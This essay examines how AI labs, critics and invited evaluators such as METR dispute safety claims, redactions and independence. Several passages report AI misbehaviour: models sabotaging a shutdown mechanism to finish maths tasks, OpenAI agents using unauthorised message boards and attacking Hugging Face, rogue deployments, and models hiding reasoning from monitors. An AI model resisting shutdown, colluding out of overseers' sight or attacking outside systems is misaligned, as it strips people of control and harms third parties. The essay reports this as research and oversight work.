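Sometimes a lab accepts the criticism, as when Fabien Roger of Anthropic told a Redwood researcher that the company's system cards were mistaken about hint tests. An admission like this is valuable, but people will keep citing the cards, so the lab should correct them too.

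Silence is harder to interpret. Stability AI contested its transparency scores in 2023 but did not respond when Wan and colleagues invited it to take part in the 2025 index. Zhipu AI did not respond either. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined. One company told the team it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A company that doesn't reply may have an equally ordinary reason. A critic can report what they asked and when, but shouldn't present silence as an admission.

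### OpenAI's answers to METR

OpenAI's response to METR's review of gpt-oss-120b is specific enough to check point by point. OpenAI was planning to let anyone download the model's weights. Its *gpt-oss* model card explains that attackers could then retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and that OpenAI would have no way to withdraw it. Before the release, OpenAI therefore maliciously retrained the model itself to see how dangerous it could become. It asked METR and other outsiders to review the method.

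METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) sets out METR's recommendations and OpenAI's response. OpenAI would consider only recommendations relevant to catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17 and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17, but METR's figures add up to eight. The difference may come from a request that METR counted as only partly met.

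| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI was much more willing to improve its planned experiments than to add new ones. METR refers readers to the model card for OpenAI's reasons.

METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations. Two of these concerned ProtocolQA, the test in which a model looks for mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR thought this test especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which the earlier o3 model had not beaten the experts. METR asked for more checks on the test. An earlier version had overstated models' scores, and OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. METR also wanted the malicious training to resemble ProtocolQA more closely, so OpenAI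 added laboratory procedures that o3 had inserted errors into.

METR judged another recommendation generously. It had asked for charts showing how scores on biology and hacking tests changed when the model used more computing power to answer. OpenAI provided them for only one test, but METR counted the recommendation as carried out.

The remaining disagreement was over what would make OpenAI classify a model as High risk. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process" covering test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR raised the point again after OpenAI had published its results, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk. It did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. The two answers are compatible, since a lab can set thresholds in advance and still consider other evidence. But outsiders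 can't verify that the thresholds exist or tell how close gpt-oss came to them.

OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reported that the maliciously retrained model scored about as well as, or slightly better than, the best existing open-weight models on biological tests. OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for the release. METR did not assess whether the release was a good idea.

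METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions but removed, at OpenAI's request, a passage about the missing criteria that compared an early draft of the paper with the published version. METR disclosed the cut in a footnote, so readers at least know that something about the central disagreement was removed.

### When a lab is the critic

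Labs also dispute safety research by outsiders. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a set of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 did this often, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro did it less often.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about their instructions and tested this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. The company had an interest in the answer, since Gemini is its own model. In the team's test, the model requested maths problems one at a time and had to submit its answers at the end. On its third request, it was told that the next request would shut it down. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model made that next request immediately. This was stricter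 than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. The rate rose to 84% when the instructions said that a shutdown might come and that Gemini should comply, and to 100% when they also said that shutdown took priority over everything else. Gemini still complied every time when the team told it that a newer model would replace it. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each test. All three models also complied every time when the order to shut down came after they had submitted their answers.

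A model with a perfect score may still fail in rare cases. If a model resisted in 0.3% of cases, it would have about a 5% chance (0.997^1000) of showing no resistance in 1,000 independent runs. The team acknowledged that resistance might reappear with more runs or in a modified test. It concluded that Palisade's test was poor evidence of a drive to survive, though it did not rule one out. It also agreed that models that misread their instructions could cause real accidents.

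When the team did this work, Palisade had released transcripts but not yet its code. The team used the transcripts to reconstruct the test and to check that models behaved similarly. Palisade then published a follow-up in which clearer instructions did not completely stop the resistance. The team tried Palisade's wording in its own test, confirmed that it worked less well than the team's wording, and added the comparison to its post.

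Some readers thought the original instructions were clear enough. One compared the test to a maths quiz in which you have agreed to let someone take your pen, and asked whether you would hide it. A member of the team replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It did so in 89% of the runs in which it resisted shutdown despite the advance warning. Another reader argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is just the kind of reasoning that makes advanced AI dangerous, and that clearer instructions can suppress it only one case at a time. This is a serious reason not to take comfort from the result, but it doesn't support the idea that the models wanted to survive.

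Palisade Research mostly agreed with DeepMind. In the comments under its fundraising post, *Help keep AI under human control*, it replied that the models seemed to be trying to complete their task, and that it had never claimed they had a general wish to survive. It added that DeepMind's key instruction had not ended shutdown resistance in every model Palisade tried. It also pointed out that people who search hard enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, and probably one that produces it, so readers need to know how much searching went into a result. Palisade said it had found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt.

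By then the two sides agreed about most of the evidence, but a reader could easily have missed this. Palisade's fundraising post repeated the finding without mentioning DeepMind's analysis. It also listed as a success that a congressman, Scott Perry, had cited Palisade's work at a hearing as showing that an AI sometimes put its own goals ahead of its programmers'. Someone hearing that would probably imagine a machine with ambitions of its own, whereas Palisade and DeepMind both thought the models were largely pursuing a task that a user had set. Palisade did say in the post that most experiments of this kind show only that a model can behave in a certain way, and reveal less about when or why.

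### What critics owe when they are wrong

Palisade had no false result to retract, since DeepMind had challenged the interpretation and not the observation. But a link to DeepMind's analysis would have helped potential donors, and anyone in Congress who relied on the finding, understand what it meant.

A critic who gets a fact wrong should correct it on the original page, with the date and the earlier wording, because other people may already have quoted the mistake. If the correction changes the conclusion, the critic should say so at the top and tell any reporters or officials known to have relied on the original version. The critic should link to the lab's reply even after rejecting its argument. Critics expect labs to handle errors in system cards this way and should meet the same standard.

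Critics can make their mistakes easier to find by publishing their data, as Palisade did with its transcripts, or by showing an independent researcher whatever is too sensitive to publish.

A successful objection can affect companies that never complained. If OpenAI shows that a scorecard question is ambiguous, Mistral may also have lost a point on it. Correcting only the disputed score rewards the company that argued hardest. Wan and colleagues changed a small number of scores to apply their criteria consistently across companies.

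## Evaluators who work inside labs by invitation

An outside critic can show that a system card's argument is weak, but usually can't find out what the missing evidence would have shown. An invited evaluator sometimes can, because the lab lets it see unreleased models, internal documents or staff. In return, the evaluator accepts limits on what it may publish. Readers get a conclusion based on much better evidence, but they may have to take part of it on trust.

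METR has published enough about its agreements with labs to show how they work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with the developers. METR did the other three, all of Chinese models, without any company's involvement.

### What the two sides have to settle

A lab can get a favourable review by asking an evaluator a narrow question, so readers need to know what the lab excluded from the scope. They also need to know how long the evaluator had on site, who chose the data, and whether the evaluator could ask for more.

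Confidentiality rules limit what an evaluator may say, sometimes even to colleagues. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to known only to a few staff. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know what it can do or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. Labs have good reason to want such rules, because an evaluator that works with several competitors is an attractive target for hackers. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

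A right of redaction lets the lab remove particular information from the evaluator's report, while a right of approval lets it block the whole report. If the lab can redact only non-public information, the evaluator should still be able to publish its overall verdict, even an unwelcome one. Many of METR's publications now begin with a redaction summary statement, a note on whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. An evaluator can write an honest statement of this kind only if its contract allows it to mention the redactions.

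Payment could give the evaluator a reason to please the lab. METR relies mainly on donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, though it uses large amounts of free model access that the labs provide. In August 2026 it reported new commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it doesn't need the labs' money, but it still needs their cooperation.

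The agreement must also specify who can withdraw and whether the public will find out. Suppose five companies take part in a study and two leave after seeing unfavourable drafts. Readers then see three fairly reassuring results and don't know that two other companies took part.

### From nondisclosure agreements to published reports

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, where it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. METR later said that nobody should regard this work as an audit. It worked under nondisclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. Nobody formally expected its findings to affect the decision to release a model.

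METR also lacked enough access for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the team's own examples) and had not tested the released version. METR called the work "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". Its correction was useful because readers who see a respected evaluator's name in a system card may assume that the evaluator approved the model.

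By August 2025, when METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI was giving it more information. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about things METR could not observe. METR said the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. OpenAI had similar control over METR's review of gpt-oss, published that October, and used that control to have a passage removed.

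METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, came from a different kind of agreement. METR asked whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, along with information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they received a draft a week before publication, about as much notice as Kaufman recommends for a small charity. METR made minor corrections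 and added some information in response.

METR also explained the weaknesses of this arrangement. A company could leave without an announcement until it approved the use of its confidential information. The companies that stayed could redact information about themselves or have METR present it anonymously. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it admitted was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not flag every one. The summary statement at the top of the report covered only the removals METR considered important, so a reader could easily think the companies had removed very little.

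METR admitted that its wish to stay on good terms with the companies affected its choices. It did not push back on every redaction, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Any careful writer would leave out a claim that is hard to defend, but readers can't tell whether METR would have been as strict with a flattering one. One reader commented under the summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The lack of comparisons is also a drawback, since a customer or legislator may want to know which company is doing worst. METR stood by its conclusions and thought the pilot was worth these compromises because it gave METR more direct access and more editorial independence than its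 earlier agreements. It wanted future assessments to have clearer rules on what companies must disclose.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found an unauthorised way to communicate during a hacking test, and some 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how outsiders investigated the incident.

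OpenAI invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to work at its offices, initially for two days. After they raised questions about the data in their first report, OpenAI invited them back for two more days, and then for another two after the second report. The extra visits gave them many more transcripts. At first they had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, picked by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

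An evaluator who sees only the transcripts a lab selected can't know whether the worst ones are missing. METR therefore took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to find the actions that produced them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. It still relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts, though it saw no sign of redaction.

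OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and compromised more of its systems after July 13, but it did not ask METR to look into either. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a fair question, though a yes could shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

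METR listed what the agreement left out. The investigators did not assess whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also did not judge OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI wrote its own report, partly informed by theirs, but the investigators did not see it before publication or check its claims. METR's involvement therefore doesn't mean that it endorsed OpenAI's account.

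The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either.

The transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of this model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR said the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and said it could not rule out deliberate deception. An evaluator with a more flexible agreement could have checked a sample with another company's model, if OpenAI had been willing to let the transcripts leave its control.

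METR took no fee, but estimated that it had used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. This access covered a research expense and did not add to METR's income. OpenAI also raised METR's limit on the amount of text it could process per minute by a factor of ten. METR could not have analysed so much data in six days without this support, which shows how much an investigation on this scale depends on the company being investigated.

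METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can tell the model's words from METR's. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model. This affected METR's answer to the question of what kind of model this was, and METR noted the removal there. METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and these changes are harder to see because brackets can't mark them.

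METR gave its reasons in a footnote. It depends on good relationships with companies, and it did not want to discourage them from calling in outside researchers after a serious incident. It said these concerns had influenced its drafting and redactions, but that it stood by its findings. The argument has some force, since OpenAI volunteered for the visit, and without it the public would have had to rely mostly on the company's own account. But such concerns are likely to influence a report most when the incident is most embarrassing, which is also when readers most need the report to be blunt. A law requiring companies to admit investigators would remove much of the reason for tact.

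### Disagreeing one claim at a time

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a good model for anyone who wants to dispute a long safety argument. In its first risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the models themselves that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen and made three general claims about the models' abilities and aims.

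METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers these claims one by one. METR rated the reasoning and the evidence for each claim separately, then said whether it agreed. It called a problem minor if it was very unlikely to change Anthropic's main conclusion. A significant problem created real uncertainty about a claim but left the main conclusion standing, and a critical one would probably affect that conclusion too. The final version listed nine minor problems, three significant ones and no critical ones. Readers can therefore see that METR agreed with Anthropic overall despite having many objections.

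METR accepted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. But it rejected some of the support for the claim. Anthropic had treated the model's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought this was barely evidence. METR also suspected that Opus 4 could reliably do hour-long software tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as one that makes 1,000 attempts and takes the most common answer. It didn't think this mattered much, because the set-up would be impractical and sabotage would require far more ability.

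METR was less satisfied with the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It wanted Anthropic to say how complex a task had to be, perhaps by giving a task length. Its more serious objection was that a model might not need to write anything down to pursue a bad aim if the reasoning was simple enough to be almost instinctive. This fits METR's finding from that summer that monitoring works well when a model has to reason in writing to get the answer.

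Anthropic had used the claim to support its conclusions about how often the model would misbehave and whether monitoring would catch it. METR thought these conclusions might be overconfident. The disagreement slightly lowered METR's confidence in the report, but METR still judged the risk low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. That reason will not apply to a much more capable model, so METR's objection could matter more for Anthropic's later reports.

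METR also compared the full text with the redacted public version. It assessed whether Anthropic's reasons for the redactions were sound, and whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest or affected any of METR's disagreements. It found them justified, but asked Anthropic to summarise some missing information about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic added a description of what it had shown METR. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist.

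Private review can hide a lab's mistakes from readers, because the lab can fix them before publication. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones in Anthropic's report. Anthropic dealt with many of them before publishing, which improved the report but left the public knowing little about the first draft's errors.

METR handled this better in 2026. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and listed the differences between its reviews. It did the same in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

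In the May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not think that Anthropic's evidence established it. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating all of it.

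Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

Anthropic planned to revise its report after METR's criticism. METR published its original *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* alongside an updated version, and recommended that people read the original. In the updated version, METR still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Publishing both versions let readers see the original criticism and how much of it remained in the update.

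### When the best evidence is secret

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto its findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything behind its safety decisions, so it would let evaluators see the confidential parts and share their evidence and reasoning with the public.

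Five days later, METR published a review that still followed older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They called the review fairly lightweight because they had relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

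In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much deeper investigation into how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. Its redaction summary is far less reassuring. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

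| METR publication (2026) | Company's stated powers | What METR said about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact its own non-public information or leave silently; no approval | Nothing important missing except where noted |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Redact non-public information | Nothing important missing except where noted |
| Misalignment review, October | Veto or redact | No redactions |
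| Research acceleration assessment, November | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence missing |

Anthropic removed nothing when it had a veto but a great deal in November, when it had less power. This is probably because METR had seen far more in November. A statement that nothing was redacted can mean that a company was open with the public, or that it never showed the evaluator anything very sensitive. Even an unused veto can affect a report, because evaluators may write more cautiously when they know the company could block publication.

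Alongside the assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined what Anthropic had said about the same subject in August. METR agreed that the models of July 15 had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's reviewers had read a private version of the report and extensive internal data, and Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing this direct challenge to its judgement.

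Unlike Mowshowitz, METR could examine Anthropic's internal data, but it couldn't show readers most of the key evidence. METR said much of this undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about it. When the evidence is this ambiguous, a second evaluator with the same access would be very useful, because readers would learn whether independent experts tend to agree.

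Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, that the field needs public evidence before it can have meaningful audits. Cotra points out that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment tests may mean only that a model has learned to pass the tests. Without agreed standards like those behind a financial audit, an evaluator who gives only a short opinion is asking people to trust their private judgement. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but each redaction makes it harder for other researchers to develop the standards Cotra wants.

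### Who counts as independent

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected the comparison in September. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR had too few staff, was not independent enough, and had only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

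The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic can end its agreement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor over a bad report. The social ties are also a conflict of interest, though METR's published reviews are some evidence that they haven't stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. METR told readers in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold. Readers still can't know what METR would have written if it had no agreement or social ties to protect.

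Anthropic has also turned to a much larger firm, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture has the staff that Gyges thought METR lacked, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

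Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluators but says pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be big enough to survive losing one client, but its evaluation team could still depend heavily on Anthropic's money. METR takes no fee, but it can't do this kind of work without the access Anthropic provides. Pooled funding would address the financial dependence but not the dependence on access.

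### What a standard would have to cover

When Anthropic announced the agreement with Accenture, it said that no standards yet existed for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it. Of the proposals so far, Anthropic's criteria cover who the evaluator is, while METR's current policy, which it applied in November, covers what the public learns. Under that policy, METR must be free to say whether the company redacted anything and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information.

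Brundage and colleagues focus mainly on how much an auditor can verify. Their four levels of assurance range from audits over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An investigation of a few days using data supplied by the lab would rank low on this scale, however expert the investigators. Evaluators with access like an employee's should be able to make stronger checks, since they can compare what managers tell them with internal records and what other staff say.

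A company could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. METR's November assessment combined deep access with very little public evidence. Its October review had no redactions but was based on a single document. A single grade for access and freedom to publish would hide this difference, so a standard should require evaluators to report the two separately.

Several of METR's practices would also work as minimum terms in any contract. The evaluator should say who chose the questions, the dates and the data, and list the important questions that the company ruled out. It should publish its first assessment with the final one, as METR did in May, so that readers can see what changed after the company replied. It should also mark paraphrases and redactions in the text.

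The silent exit is harder to defend. METR offered it to get four competing companies into an untested process, and some of them might have refused without it. A company that has already taken part has less need for that protection. The evaluator could announce the participants before starting work, and a company that left would then have to explain why.

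## Adversarial collaboration and joint testing

Labs have a large say in what invited evaluators look at. Adversarial collaboration would give labs and their critics equal say over the test. The two sides design a study together and agree on what each possible result would mean before anyone sees the data.

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) described adversarial collaboration as an approach in which both parties to a dispute agree on tests to resolve it and run them with the help of an arbiter. They thought the method was new, but four months later they acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Edwin Locke had already done something similar with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

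The main argument for adversarial collaboration is that scientists can otherwise protect a favourite theory by choosing how to define and measure things. Clark, Costello and colleagues argued in *Keep your enemies close* (2022) that open-science rules don't prevent this, and that too many scholars do research to score points instead of answering their opponents' best arguments. Disputes about system cards have the same weakness, because the lab chooses the test and the threshold while the critic cites the most embarrassing score.

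### The protocol

Mellers and her co-authors based their advice on a dispute of their own. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described Linda to people as an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some people misread the question when they were asked how many women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists". They might have counted everyone in either group, as when someone says they invited friends and colleagues to a party.

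The two sides first had to turn this into something they could test. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is harder to misread. Kahneman accepted it as fair but predicted that people would still make the mistake, while Hertwig predicted they wouldn't. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

Mellers and colleagues recommend that each side name results that would at least partly change its mind, and say beforehand how it would interpret unexpected results. The arbiter writes this down so that nobody misremembers it later. The arbiter also settles disagreements about the design and controls the data. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other. Everyone agrees at the start to write a joint article, with separate discussions of a fixed length if they still disagree. They also agree to deadlines,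 because delay tends to cause quarrels.

Under the protocol, both sides should also expect an inconclusive first study, and each may have one more. Hertwig and Kahneman needed both extra studies. In the first experiment, people also had to estimate how many women like Linda were high school teachers. On average, they thought 24.6 out of 100 were bank tellers, while a separate group thought 40.2 fitted Hertwig's phrase. The mistake persisted, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig asked for a version without the question about teachers, and the averages became 21.4 and 21.8. Kahneman then asked for a version with five extra categories, and the gap returned, with averages of 14.3 and 22.8.

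Nobody had predicted this pattern. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people avoid it under some conditions. They still disagreed about why. According to *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, a FORRT page that tracks replications, another team repeated the study in 2021 and found the mistake again with Linda but no support for Hertwig's explanation.

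This is a typical outcome. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 people who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. Isch and his co-authors know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted a thorough defeat. Kahneman said "People don't change their minds" in a lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*.

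Most of the 29 participants found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the research was better. Twenty-seven would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, since nobody who had abandoned a project replied. The arbiters' accounts are more useful for anyone planning an adversarial collaboration. Arbiters paused heated meetings and moved the two sides into separate email threads, and one analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition each subject had been in.

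A critic of an AI lab therefore shouldn't expect the lab to concede. Adversarial collaboration mostly benefits other people, who can see what each side predicted and how far the result was from each prediction.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a much larger collaboration, run by the Cogitate Consortium. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part in this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the ability of a network to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably mostly at the back of the brain.

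Supporters of both theories designed the experiment with neutral researchers and published their predictions and the criteria for passing or failing in advance. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data. They recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They used brain scans, magnetic sensors and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull, so that neither side could easily blame a bad result on the equipment.

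| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what the person sees? | The prefrontal cortex | Mainly the back of the brain | Category (such as face or object) in both; the direction an image faced mostly at the back |
| How does activity change while the image stays on screen? | A prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | A prefrontal burst only at the start; lasting information at the back about category but not direction |
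| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly | Areas at the back, throughout | Neither pattern, on the measure agreed beforehand |

Both theories made some correct predictions but failed on something important. The missing second burst is hard to explain under the workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although the same analysis detected it in ten electrodes elsewhere. The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchronisation. This failure is easier to excuse, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the test depended on. The researchers did find the brief prefrontal link that the workspace theory predicts, using a different measure that the two sides had not agreed on beforehand.

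The dispute continued partly because the experiment tested where each theory places consciousness in the brain, not the mathematical or computational idea at the theory's core. Ferrante and colleagues admit that a theorist could change the location and keep the core idea. They also had no agreed formula for combining three predictions and three kinds of recording into a verdict, so they published the theorists' own interpretations and invited readers to decide.

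Relations between the camps were poor too. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the wider debate as sometimes acrimonious, with a particularly low point in 2023. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data. Still, supporters of each theory helped write *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which sets out plans for joint experiments on non-human primates and mice.

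A lab that lost could avoid conceding in the same way as the theorists. Most tests for dangerous capabilities use a harmless substitute for the real task, so the lab could say that the substitute wasn't the danger it had in mind. Before the test, both sides need to agree on what a bad result would mean for the broader claim.

### Forecasters who could not agree about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) investigates why informed people disagree so much about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record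 of predicting world events, and the other two were specialists.

Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and worried participants 31. The median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants. The debate may have had little to do with even these small changes, since many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they had changed their estimates.

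The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that participants hadn't tried hard enough or hadn't understood each other. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the worried group's list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

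One question can't be expected to move the sceptics much more, because they must think any answer that would greatly raise their estimates is unlikely. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% would jump to 10% if METR found these abilities. That sceptic can't think the finding is more than 1.2% likely, because 1.2% of 10% is already 0.12%.

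Most of the disagreement was about the more distant future. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, including outcomes short of extinction, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

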